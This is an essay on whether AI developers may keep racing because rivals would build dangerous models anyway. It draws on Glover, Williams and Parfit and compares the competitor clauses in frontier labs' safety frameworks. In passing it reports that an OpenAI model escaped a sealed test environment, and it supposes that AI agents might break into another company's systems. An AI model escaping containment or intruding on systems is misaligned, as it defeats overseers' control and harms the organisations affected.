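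OpenAI's response to Anthropic's November delay was friendly, but OpenAI gave up little. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people. It also called continuing to build smarter AI "imperative". Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the essay proposed shared safety standards, but did not report a matching delay by OpenAI. In a separate policy statement, OpenAI promised to work with other labs on voluntary standards, with or without government support, and to seek international agreement on when development should slow or stop.

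Nobody has produced evidence that a rival sped up because it knew another developer had paused. OpenAI rushed to launch ChatGPT because it thought a rival product was coming. Acceleration in 2026 would be difficult to see from outside, though, because companies rarely publish their training schedules. A model released a month after a competitor's pause usually results from decisions made long before the pause.

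### Why the record is thin

Each of the 2026 training delays was shorter than, or about as long as, the one to three months a leading US company might have before a close competitor passed it, so they could not test the claim that a careful developer loses its influence once it falls behind. Anthropic kept the first Claude private for longer, but it was not yet influential and its rivals did not know about the decision.

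None of the companies clearly paused alone. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post thought that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much as Anthropic planned to delay. He also suspected that Chinese companies were falling behind because distilling American models had become harder. If he was right, Anthropic's six-week delay in November may have kept the race roughly level, partly because its competitors had already lost time. The same delay might have set Anthropic back more if OpenAI had been working at full speed.

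The public record is also selective, because it includes pauses that companies announced or could not easily hide but omits any they quietly abandoned when a competitor moved. Nor can anyone observe what would have happened without the known pauses. Without its pause, OpenAI might have released Astra earlier, or its agents might have broken into another company's systems and forced a longer stop.

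## Whether "others would do it anyway" justifies going on

The pauses so far have been too short to show whether a unilateral pause backfires. Suppose that if one developer stops, others build equally dangerous models at about the same time. Would that justify the developer in continuing? Philosophers debated the same question about weapons research long before frontier AI developers existed.

Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) begins with a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if nobody in his country did this work, but says, correctly, that if he refuses, someone else will do it. Glover expected most people to reject this argument from replaceability once they saw that it would also excuse working as a hired killer or a concentration camp guard, since somebody can always be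 found to do those jobs. Yet he thought the argument very hard to refute, especially for people who judge actions by their consequences.

A developer can use "others would do it anyway" as an excuse for going on or as a reason to go on. It is only an excuse if the developer's replacement would do the same harm, because going on then makes nothing worse. But if the replacement would do more harm, as Anthropic fears, stopping makes things worse, and the developer may even have a duty to go on.

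### Only the difference counts

Consequentialists hold that the right act is the one with the best results. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, explains why they should count only the difference an act makes. In his example, floodwater has trapped a hundred miners, and four people can save them. A fifth person could join the four, or go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. The four would save the miners without her, so if she joins them, she saves no one extra and the ten die. Dividing the credit equally among the rescuers would wrongly favor joining, because her share would be twenty lives.

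Parfit applies the same reasoning to harm. X tricks a man into drinking poison, which will kill him painfully within minutes. Y can save another person's life, but only by doing something that kills the poisoned man at once and without pain. Parfit thinks Y should do it, because Y kills the man but leaves him no worse off, and X is the real murderer. A careful developer that takes a reckless one's place could compare itself to Y, because the danger was coming anyway and its involvement makes the outcome less bad.

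Y, however, knows that the man is about to die, whereas a developer can only estimate what its rivals will do. That estimate has to be very good to support the claim that going on makes "no difference". Parfit warns against ignoring small chances of great harm. We may be able to ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but a nuclear engineer should take the same chance of killing a million people seriously. If a developer's work adds only a hundredth of a percentage point to the risk of human extinction, the expected loss is still about 800,000 lives, counting only people now alive. So a low marginal risk (the difference one developer makes to the total) is a much weaker excuse than a marginal risk of zero.

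Glover makes a similar point about harm that many people cause together. In his example, a hundred bandits each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. A week later, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice what any single bandit now takes, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, each person answers for a fraction of it. A developer that brings dangerous AI forward by a few days is in the bandits' position if several others do the same.

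He also thought that the weapons scientist had left out most of the consequences. A scientist who refuses the job can look for more useful work. Refusing on principle also does a little to discredit the research, which a rival candidate's failure to get the job would not do. And he can campaign against such weapons without looking like a hypocrite. Critics of Anthropic also raise the problem of hypocrisy. The company's current policy recommends industry-wide safety standards that it does not promise to meet alone, and one reader of Karnofsky's defence compared this to preaching veganism while eating meat.

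Glover conceded that these side effects will not always settle the matter. A little-known scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do more good by taking the job. But he added that it could matter enormously if someone like Bertrand Russell broke with the majority. A frontier developer is closer to Russell than to the little-known scientist, because it has few competitors and governments watch what it does. So even for a strict consequentialist, replaceability excuses a developer only if its refusal would not change what its rivals or governments do.

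### Responsibility for one's own part

Bernard Williams, in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), describes George, a chemist who has just finished his doctorate. He is in poor health and can't find work, and his wife's job supports the family but is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological warfare. When George says that he opposes such weapons, the older man replies that refusing won't close the laboratory, and that the post would go to another young chemist who has no scruples and would speed up the research. The older man is making the offer partly because the other candidate's zeal alarms him.

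If only consequences matter, George should obviously accept. Bernard Williams doubted that this could be the right answer. Consequentialists hold people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. Williams called this doctrine negative responsibility and objected that it leaves out the idea that "each of us is specially responsible for what he does".

In his other example, soldiers in a South American town are about to shoot twenty captives. Their captain tells a visitor, Jim, that if he shoots one of them, the rest will go free. If Jim refuses, a soldier called Pedro will kill all twenty. Jim would then bear some responsibility for the deaths, because he could have prevented them, but he would not have made Pedro shoot. The captain would be lying if he said Jim had left them no alternative. Similarly, if Anthropic stopped and a rival then released a badly guarded model,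 the rival would have chosen to do so. Anthropic is responsible first for the danger from its own models, however much danger its rivals' models add.

Some campaigners for a pause take this position. One of the best known in the United States holds that every developer has a moral duty not to advance dangerous capabilities, whatever the others do, although she would prefer them all to stop together. Karnofsky thinks a lone pause could one day be right on non-consequentialist grounds as well as for its effects.

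Glover replied that other people suffer for this kind of integrity. He criticized a line from Alexander Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture, that the lie may come into the world and even rule it, but not through me. Glover admired people who live by this principle, but thought one could admire someone's character without agreeing with their decision. If Jim said that he couldn't bring himself to shoot, he would be showing a fine quality that had too strong a hold on him. If he said that he had to protect his integrity even though nineteen people would die, he would be thinking too much about himself. A company that refused to take part in wrongdoing while a worse one took its place would be open to the same criticism.

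The criticism is fairer when applied to Jim than to an AI developer. The captives are begging Jim to accept, so he would be acting at the request and for the benefit of the people he endangers. Most of the people frontier models endanger have had no say. Jim also knows exactly how many people will die if he accepts and if he refuses. The less certain a developer is about what its rivals would do, the more its decision to go on looks like an ordinary case of putting strangers at risk for an uncertain benefit.

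Employees face George's choice too. Joe Carlsmith described his own decision in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, written when he left a charitable funder in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. He believed that without a race, the benefits of current AI development would not justify its risks, and he supported strong, coordinated restraint. He still took the job, and promised to leave if his view of the risk or of his own usefulness changed enough. George could accept on similar terms, but he would have to notice if the job was biasing his judgment.

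### What the developers do together

If we count only the difference each person makes, no one acts wrongly when several people each do enough to cause the harm. In one of Parfit's cases, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither shooter makes a difference, so neither harms him in Parfit's sense, but Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that neither acts wrongly. He argued in 1984 that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, and that the people responsible are the smallest group who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

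This rule gives an answer about the labs with risks of 2, 3 and 5 per cent when a terrorist will pick the least guarded model. The safest lab's marginal risk is zero, but the total of 5 per cent divides into three parts:

| Part of the 5 per cent risk | Who would have to withdraw to remove it |
|---|---|
| 2 points | The riskiest lab |
| 1 more point | The riskiest and middle labs together |
| The last 2 points | All three labs |

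By Parfit's rule, the safest lab shares responsibility with the other labs for the last two points and has none for the first three. That seems a fair description of a careful company whose competitors are careless.

Parfit later changed his mind, arguing in *What We Together Do* (1988), an unfinished draft, that consequentialists never need to appeal to what groups do. Each person may act rightly, given what the others are doing, even though they act wrongly together. Groups do not make decisions or deserve blame apart from their members, so the practical question is always what each member should do on the evidence available.

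Under Parfit's new view, a developer has to show that pausing alone does some harm to justify going on. He thinks that when trying alone for a better outcome would do no harm even if others failed to join in, a person should try if there is the slightest chance that enough others will. So if a lone pause left total risk unchanged and sacrificed nothing that mattered, a developer would have to pause on the chance that others would follow.

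The more a lone pause would raise the risk, the more likely it must be that others will follow for the pause to be justified. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a lone pause by the safest lab raises total risk from 9.7 to 10.8 per cent. Suppose also that if both rivals follow, the total falls to 4.9 per cent, with half of each lab's risk remaining because of models already in use. The lab would be risking an increase of 1.1 points for a possible fall of 4.8, so it should pause if it thinks the chance that both will follow is above about 18 per cent.

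### If every developer reasons the same way

People in Immanuel Kant's tradition ask instead what would happen if everyone in the same position acted on the same reason. Their best argument is that if "the others will go on anyway" justifies Anthropic in continuing, it equally justifies OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Moonshot. Each company then correctly predicts that the others will continue, and so continues itself. But the predictions are true only because every company has accepted the argument, and all of them might have preferred that everyone stop.

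Glover reports an objection by the philosopher David Lyons that the answer to "What if everyone did that?" depends on how one describes the act. If every scientist worked on chemical weapons, the result would be alarming. But the weapons scientist can describe his policy more narrowly, as accepting such work only when someone equally qualified would otherwise do it. If everyone followed that policy, it seems there would be no more weapons than before, and the test would give the same answer as asking what difference one person makes.

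The narrower policy doesn't justify the developers' racing, though. Suppose each of them follows the rule "go on if the others would, and stop if they would stop". Each obeys the rule when all of them are racing, and also when all of them have paused. So the rule is no reason to prefer a race to a pause, and which one they end up with depends on what they expect of one another. Parfit's draft discusses a case with this structure, devised by Donald Regan, in which two people can each do the best thing given the other's choice and still end up with the second-best result. In the terms of the earlier payoff tables, it is an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer that raced while the others paused could not say it was racing because they were.

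The obvious reply is that a developer has to act on what others will do, since wishing that they reasoned differently won't make the world safer. Glover gives the example of a state in a balance of nuclear terror. If it considers only what would happen if every state disarmed, it will disarm, and if it disarms alone, the others may destroy it. An opponent of a lone US pause makes almost the same comparison. He favours treaties to reduce nuclear arsenals, but would not want NATO to destroy its weapons while Russia and China kept theirs.

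Parfit agreed that ignoring what others will do can be disastrous, so the reply succeeds against the view that a developer must pause whatever happens. But the reply is compatible with considerable restraint. The same opponent thought a country could usefully cut its arsenal as a gesture of good faith if it kept enough to deter an attack. An AI developer could do the equivalent by pausing for less time than its lead over its competitors.

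A developer also has some influence over what others will do. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit adds that someone who has done the best they could alone may still have failed to do what they ought. They should also have asked whether they belonged to a group that could do better, and persuaded the group to do so if they could. Anthropic's calls for the whole field to slow down are an attempt to do this, and they make its position easier to defend than that of a company that cites its rivals' behaviour without trying to change it.

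Glover uses the term "spirals" for expectations that reinforce themselves, as when people sell a currency and others lose confidence and sell too. He thought consequentialists should count an act's contribution to a spiral even when nobody can say where the spiral begins or how fast it will go. A developer that announces it will not stop alone gives its rivals a further reason to expect a race, and they may then make similar announcements. A developer that treats its rivals' plans as fixed will overlook this harm from going on, or at least from saying in advance that it will.

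### Judging one's own case

The duty to go on depends on the developer being more careful than whoever would replace it. Several developers may each believe they are the most careful, though at most one can be right. Suppose that only the most capable model matters, that the labs with risks of 2, 3 and 5 per cent all sincerely believe they are the safest, and that nobody has better evidence. An outsider should then think the leader is equally likely to be any of the three. The leader's expected risk is therefore 3.3 per cent, the same as that of a randomly chosen replacement, so the leader cannot justify staying in front by claiming to be more careful.

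Developers also have strong incentives to believe the convenient answer. One reader of Karnofsky's defence was astonished that people had discussed the change at such length without mentioning how much Amodei, and Karnofsky through his marriage, stood to gain when Anthropic listed its shares. A financial interest is a reason to ask for evidence that doesn't depend on the company's own judgement, though it doesn't make an argument wrong.

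Karpf thinks Amodei's sincerity is little protection, because good intentions are "easily warped in utterly predictable ways". His example is effective altruism, a movement that set out to do as much good as possible with its money and, as he tells it, ended up buying a castle. He also doubts that evaluators working inside Anthropic could correct the company's bias, because they would probably earn a fraction of what its staff do and would sooner or later apply for jobs there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron before it collapsed. A company could require its board to approve any decision to continue for competitive reasons, but the directors may share the company's interests.

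A developer can test its own reasoning with a simple thought experiment. In the online argument over a lone US pause, one participant suggested imagining that China had credibly stopped first and listing the reasons to welcome it. The United States would have more time, might feel less need to hurry, and would have less Chinese work to copy. The developer can then check how many of these reasons would apply if the United States stopped instead. Anyone who thinks a rival's pause would make the world safer but their own would make it more dangerous needs to point to a real difference between the two. There may be one, such as better safeguards or a larger lead, but the rival has to be able to check it.

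### The most optimistic developer decides

Even developers with no selfish motives would go ahead too often if each relied on its own judgement. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all want to serve the common good, any one of whom can take a step that affects everybody. The person who most underestimates the harm is the most likely to take it. Schubert's (2022) examples include leaking information about weapons, a single country altering the climate to limit global warming, and introducing rabbits to Australia. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to auctions, where the winner may have paid too much because everyone else valued the item less.

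Suppose five developers are each deciding whether to train a model that is too dangerous. Each has an 80 per cent chance of realising this, independently of the others. The chance that all five hold back is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, so there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one goes ahead. If they had all agreed to follow the majority's judgement, that chance would be about 6 per cent.

The unilateralist's curse applies to continuing because any one developer can expose everyone to a dangerous model, while a complete halt requires all of them to stop. The replaceability argument makes this worse, because once the most optimistic of the five developers starts training, the other four can justify training too by saying that the danger is coming anyway. If they do, one mistaken judgement leads to five dangerous models, four of them built by companies that had correctly judged the model too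 dangerous.

A defender of going on could argue that the unilateralist's curse also applies to pausing. If a lone pause does raise total risk, then a single developer can impose that risk on everyone, and the developer that most underestimates the harm of pausing is the most likely to pause. This is a fair point about long pauses by a leader. It is weaker against short pauses, because a developer that learns it was wrong to pause can start again, while nobody can recall a stolen or published model.

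Schubert's remedies include deciding as a group, talking to the others before acting, and deferring to what the others believe or do. Deference is hard to apply here because developers may act against their beliefs. If four of them think a model is too dangerous but are training it because a fifth is, a newcomer who copies their behaviour will go ahead, but one who follows their opinion will not. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post that defends acting alone, also observes that people tend to mention the curse when they want to stop somebody else.

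The leading developer has the weakest grounds for assuming that others would go on anyway. A follower can point to models that others have already built, but nobody has yet built the models the leader is considering. When its rivals reach the same point some months later, they may look at the evidence and decide to stop.

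## How scaling policies write competitors into their promises

A developer that would hold back only if its rivals did the same can write that condition into its scaling policy. Williams and colleagues found thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) took competitors' models into account in some way when judging risk. These provisions all appeared between October 2024 and April 2025, apart from a narrow exception that Anthropic made in 2023.

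Most of these clauses let a company relax its safeguards, or count its model as less dangerous, when similar models are already available. In its current policy, Anthropic also promises to delay if its rivals are far behind or are being careful themselves.

### Anthropic's exception for reckless rivals

Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause had one exception, for an "extreme emergency", such as when "a clearly bad actor is scaling in so reckless a manner" that a global catastrophe is likely to follow soon. Anthropic might then loosen its own restrictions if AI would help to stop that actor, but only in consultation with government authorities.

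Version 2, published in October 2024, made the exception much wider. It now applied if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The developer no longer had to be a bad actor or close to causing a global catastrophe. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small, so it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and work hard to persuade the US government to regulate. The clause no longer mentioned consulting the government first.

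Anthropic could also rewrite the policy. Karnofsky noted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company had always warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

Under these rules, Anthropic had to pause unless a rival's behaviour gave it a reason not to. Version 3, which replaced them in February 2026, allows Anthropic to continue unless it has good evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind. The table compares the two policies when a model has passed a dangerous threshold and Anthropic's safeguards are not ready.

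| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One is about to pass the threshold with weaker safeguards | May lower its own safeguards and go on | May go on |
| Too little to tell | Must pause | May go on |
| All those close to the threshold have strong safeguards | Must pause | Must delay until it matches them |
| None is close to the threshold | Must pause | Must delay while it has a significant lead |

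The second row may matter most. Anthropic admits in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. It no longer has to pause in such cases.

### Company plans and industry recommendations

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page on 2 December. Its main table covers four dangers: AI that helps people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, AI that helps well-funded teams invent new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and AI that automates research. For each danger, one column lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies, and another lists what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic writes that it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to the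 industry-wide measures.

For known weapons, the two columns are nearly the same. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its current protections, which include filters on the model's answers and controls against theft, and expects these to meet the industry standard. But these protections have had gaps. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company ran 133 million exchanges with contractors without those filters over eleven months. The figure comes from one of the regular risk reports that version 3 requires Anthropic to publish.

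For automated research, the columns are far apart. The industry column asks each developer for a strong argument on three points:

- Nobody, including a team backed by a leading state, would become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its models or stealing them.
- No insider, including the chief executive, could use the models to cause one.
- The models do not have dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own.

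Security would probably have to reach about the fourth of RAND's five levels. In its own column, Anthropic plans to run ambitious security research projects, log and analyse all its critical AI development work, test its models' alignment systematically, get better than outside testers at finding ways round its filters, and publish the results. Anthropic could do all of this without securing its models against theft by a state.

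The industry security standard also depends on what competitors do. Developers must defend against the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime, but developers in such a regime need not treat one another as threats. A common rule would therefore make the standard somewhat easier to meet.

### When Anthropic promises to delay

The promises about competitors are in Appendix A of the policy, which sets out three scenarios. Two of the scenarios apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

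| Scenario | What Anthropic must know | What it promises | Does it promise to delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has done so |
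| General upleveling | There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

Anthropic's promise to delay when it is in the lead avoids the main danger of a lone pause, because Anthropic can resume before a less careful rival overtakes it. But if one US company can stop capability research for only one to three months before another passes it, the delay would have to be shorter than that. Anthropic does not define "soon" or a "significant" lead.

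When competitors have strong safety measures, Anthropic has to delay only if its own are weaker. The wording does not specify whether it must match the best of them or some average. This scenario becomes less likely as more companies approach the threshold, because all of them must have strong measures. If four companies each had an independent 80 per cent chance of being able to show that their models were safe, the chance that all four could do so would be about 41 per cent.

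Appendix A of Anthropic's scaling policy does not promise to delay when a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards, the situation Anthropic had in mind when it dropped its old promise. Anthropic may still choose to pause in that situation. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (April 2026) added a statement to the appendix that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the scenarios don't cover.

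### A harder threshold to cross

Anthropic has kept the wording of the three scenarios since April but changed what counts as a highly capable model. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) defined it as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Since version 3.1, Anthropic has considered the threshold crossed if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI doubles the rate of progress.

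In April, Anthropic defined doubling as twice the rate of progress it would expect without significant help from AI. In July, it also required progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed significantly to the research, measured over at least three generations of models.

For example, suppose a measure of AI capability rose by 10 points a year during its fastest sustained period before AI helped much with research. Suppose it now rises by 13 points a year, but would rise by only 6 without AI's help. In April, the 13-point rise would have counted as a doubling because it is above 12, twice the rate without AI's help. Since July, the rise has had to reach 20, twice the rate in that earlier period.

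Anthropic explained that AI's help might only offset a slowdown from other causes, in which case there could be good reason to expect steady progress rather than runaway acceleration. This is a reasonable way to define the danger, but it means that Anthropic's two promises to delay apply later than they would have under the April wording.

### Going on because of marginal risk

If Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own impose a high level of risk across the industry, and its reasons for going on include a marginal risk analysis, its next Risk Report must cover four subjects:

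- how its current and future models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors
- how these comparisons affected its assessment of the risk
- what benefits would come from keeping its existing models or building stronger ones, including its contribution to safety research and policy
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

A Risk Report normally needs approval from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. If marginal risk analysis plays a "major role" in a decision to move forward, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, must also approve the report.

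These rules are the most detailed that any of the six companies has published on the subject, but they have gaps. The policy does not specify who decides whether the analysis played a major role. The board and the trust approve a report that appears only every three to six months, so their approval might come after the company has started using a new model internally. The board also needs only to consult the trust before changing the rules.

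The four subjects do not include whether Anthropic's own progress makes its rivals more dangerous. The company did discuss this in its first *Risk Report* (February 2026). It acknowledged that it might speed up other developers because they could distil its models or learn from leaked techniques, and because its commercial success attracts investment and increases the supply of chips. It was unsure whether faster AI development raised or lowered risk overall. Faster development leaves less time for safety research and regulation, but it might preserve democracies' lead and bring advanced AI into a world with fewer spare chips.

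### Whether Anthropic has relied on it

In February, Anthropic concluded that the benefits of continuing outweighed the risks, and it did not need a marginal risk analysis to do so. It based this on risk ratings of "very low" for automated research, "very low but not negligible" for sabotage by AI and for known chemical and biological weapons, and low but substantially uncertain for new weapons. It added that its account of the benefits might become "more load-bearing" if the risks rose.

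In these ratings, Anthropic uses "absolute" risk to mean the risk across the industry if every developer had models and practices like its own. This test is stricter than assessing one company alone, because small risks from several developers add up.

In its next report, published in August, Anthropic raised its rating for misaligned AI from very low to low, still well short of the high rating that would require the extra disclosures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomed the company's coverage of both absolute and marginal risk. He also noted that the trust had not used its power to request an external review of the report, and thought it should at least do so next time.

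Nothing in these ratings suggests that Anthropic has yet gone ahead because of its competitors' actions. But the extra rules apply only once the company itself concludes that the risk is high, so a developer that kept rating the risk as low would never have to publish its comparison with competitors or ask the trust for approval.

### OpenAI's minimum standard

OpenAI's first safety policy, in 2023, did not mention competitors' models as a reason to change its safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI added a section on marginal risk, under which it may adjust the safeguards it requires for its own models if another developer builds or releases a model with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep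 its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

Anthropic's version 2 had no minimum standard like this. If every developer followed OpenAI's rule, it could not start a race to the bottom, because the developer with the weakest safeguards would have no weaker competitor to justify lowering them. But a single reckless company that didn't follow the rule could lead the others to lower their safeguards almost to its own level.

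The requirement not to increase overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but whether it does depends on how harm arises. Suppose the safest of the three labs, whose risks are 2, 3 and 5 per cent, weakens its safeguards until its own risk is just under 5 per cent. If an attacker always chooses the least guarded model, total risk stays at 5 per cent and the requirement allows the change. If each lab's models could cause harm independently, total risk rises from 9.7 to almost 12.5 per cent, which OpenAI would presumably have to count as a meaningful increase.

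Williams and colleagues doubted that any company could confirm these facts reliably. It would have to establish that the rival's model had crossed the threshold, which companies struggle to do even for their own models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in 2025 before it had determined whether the model needed them. A company would also have to know the rival's safeguards, some of which are secret or hard to detect from the model's behaviour, and decide how large an increase in risk is "meaningful". Competitive pressure could bias each judgement. Companies can reduce the problem by testing one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done.

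Lowering safeguards could also expose a company to lawsuits. A company that recognised a danger and guarded against it, then weakened those safeguards because of a competitor, will find it harder to claim in court that any resulting harm was unforeseeable.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, contained no such clause. In February 2025 the company wrote that its adoption of certain protective measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025 but kept the reasoning that some measures are much less valuable to society unless the whole industry applies them. The September version does not state what Google DeepMind will do if the rest of the industry does not apply them.

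The company is more specific about protecting model weights from theft. It may lower its recommended security level for a model whose abilities are not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security. This makes sense when the other model's weights are published, since a thief gains little by stealing a model similar to one anyone can download. It is less convincing when the other model is available only through a company's website, because that model's weights may still be hard to steal.

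Meta's 2025 framework includes the comparison in its definition of danger. A model reaches the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Suppose two companies finish equally dangerous models in the same week, and either would be enough for an attacker. Each company could say that the attack would have been possible without its model, so neither model would be critical. Parfit's two shooters could make the same argument, since either shot alone would have killed the victim.

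If a model falls below the threshold, Meta also weighs its benefits when deciding how to release it, which might lead Meta to accept weaker safeguards. A company with a clause like OpenAI's could then cite Meta's model as a reason to relax its own safeguards.

Microsoft and Amazon took a milder approach in their 2025 frameworks. Both consider how much a model helps an attacker beyond what other tools already provide. Microsoft explicitly includes open-weight models among those tools, and Amazon's wording could include them. Neither company says it will lower its safeguards because of a competitor, but each new model on the market could make the next one seem to add less danger.

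### What the law allows

Companies can follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The code separates security measures, which protect the model itself, from safety measures, which are meant to prevent harmful behaviour and misuse. It appears to let a company compare its model with open-weight ones for security, but Williams and colleagues found it unclear whether a company may do the same for safety.

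California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but does not specify how they should respond to competitors. It leaves most of the framework's contents to them, so a company could include a clause about its rivals. The law does affect the baseline, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information only if it is already public in a similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore can't use that exclusion just because a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer. Anthropic's policy does not adopt this definition, and the company deals with the law's requirements in separate documents.

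### The threshold of November 2026

Anthropic's scenarios became more than hypothetical on 10 November 2026, when the company announced that it had met its threshold for automated research, as Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. It had earlier warned investors, while preparing to list its shares, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It based this decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on the abilities of its current ones. On 9 November, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold by mid-July.

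The two statements are compatible, because either an expected or an observed acceleration can meet the threshold. But Appendix A refers to highly capable models, and by Anthropic's account Mythos 5.2 was not one. The promises about such models would apply in November only if Anthropic was about to develop one. Its expectations for future models suggest that it thought it was, although "imminently" could mean weeks or many months.

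If Anthropic had been in the lead, it would have had to delay development and deployment until it could argue strongly that catastrophic risk was contained, or until its lead was no longer significant. This promise applied only if Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a highly capable model. Public test scores would not be enough, because companies have unreleased models and because the threshold depends on how fast research is accelerating inside each company. Reviews like METR's, in which Anthropic shared extensive private data, could provide that evidence if its competitors agreed to them. But Amodei thought that US companies were rarely more than a few months apart, so the promise probably did not apply unless "soon" means a matter of weeks.

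If its competitors had strong safety measures, Anthropic would have had to match their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it did. The evidence for those measures would have to cover every company about to develop a highly capable model, perhaps in the form of risk reports checked by independent reviewers, so one close competitor without a strong case for safety would keep the promise from applying. The public evidence suggested that competitors' measures were not strong enough. One of OpenAI's models had escaped from a sealed test environment in September, and US companies could not yet protect their models from a hostile state's hackers.

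The **general upleveling** promise does not depend on the research threshold, so it could also have applied before November. OpenAI's new monitoring system is a possible trigger. If Anthropic had strong evidence that the system was significantly better than its own, and could build one at a similar cost, it would have to make a significant effort to match it but would not have to stop work in the meantime. Moonshot's removal of cyberattack material from its training data would be a less likely trigger, because cyberattacks are not one of the four dangers in Anthropic's table.

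So Appendix A probably did not require Anthropic to delay anything in November. Under version 2, a company that crossed a threshold without the required safeguards had to stop or invoke the exception for careless rivals. Under version 3, the main consequence may be greater scrutiny. Anthropic's next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027. If the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information an outside researcher would need to judge the risk, at least one independent reviewer must see a nearly complete version and publish an assessment. If Anthropic concludes that the industry-wide risk has become high and cites its competitors as a reason to continue, it must also publish the four-part analysis.

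Amodei listed the pretraining delay Anthropic announced on 30 November among the company's voluntary actions. He also said Anthropic could delay further "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). That condition refers to Anthropic's own safeguards and does not mention competitors, so in this respect it is closer to the 2023 promise than to Appendix A.

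### The clauses compared

The table covers only clauses that let a company continue, relax its safeguards or count its model as less dangerous because of other developers' models. It gives the 2025 wording for every company except Anthropic. A dash means the clause sets no such condition.

| Policy | Trigger | Evidence | Approval | Disclosure | Minimum safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2 (2024–26) | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and poses a serious risk | – | – | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own | – |
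| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | Industry-wide risk is high, and Anthropic cites rivals' risks as a reason to go on | Comparison of models and safeguards, with no set standard of proof | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, if the comparison plays a major role | Four-part analysis in a Risk Report | Present protections against chemical and biological weapons |
| OpenAI (2025) | A rival builds or releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Rigorous confirmation, and a judgement that overall risk will not meaningfully rise | – | Announce the change and share supporting information | More protective than the rival's |
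| Google DeepMind (2025), security only | Publicly available models have similar abilities and weaker security | – | – | – | – |
| Meta (2025) | The catastrophe could happen without Meta's model | – | – | – | – |

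## What makes a conditional promise credible

A promise to pause if others do gives rivals a reason to pause, but only if they believe it. The promise is hard to believe when the company making it can rewrite its policy whenever it likes.

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how giving up one's options can change what others do. An army that burns the bridges behind it cannot retreat, and an enemy that knows this may decide not to attack.

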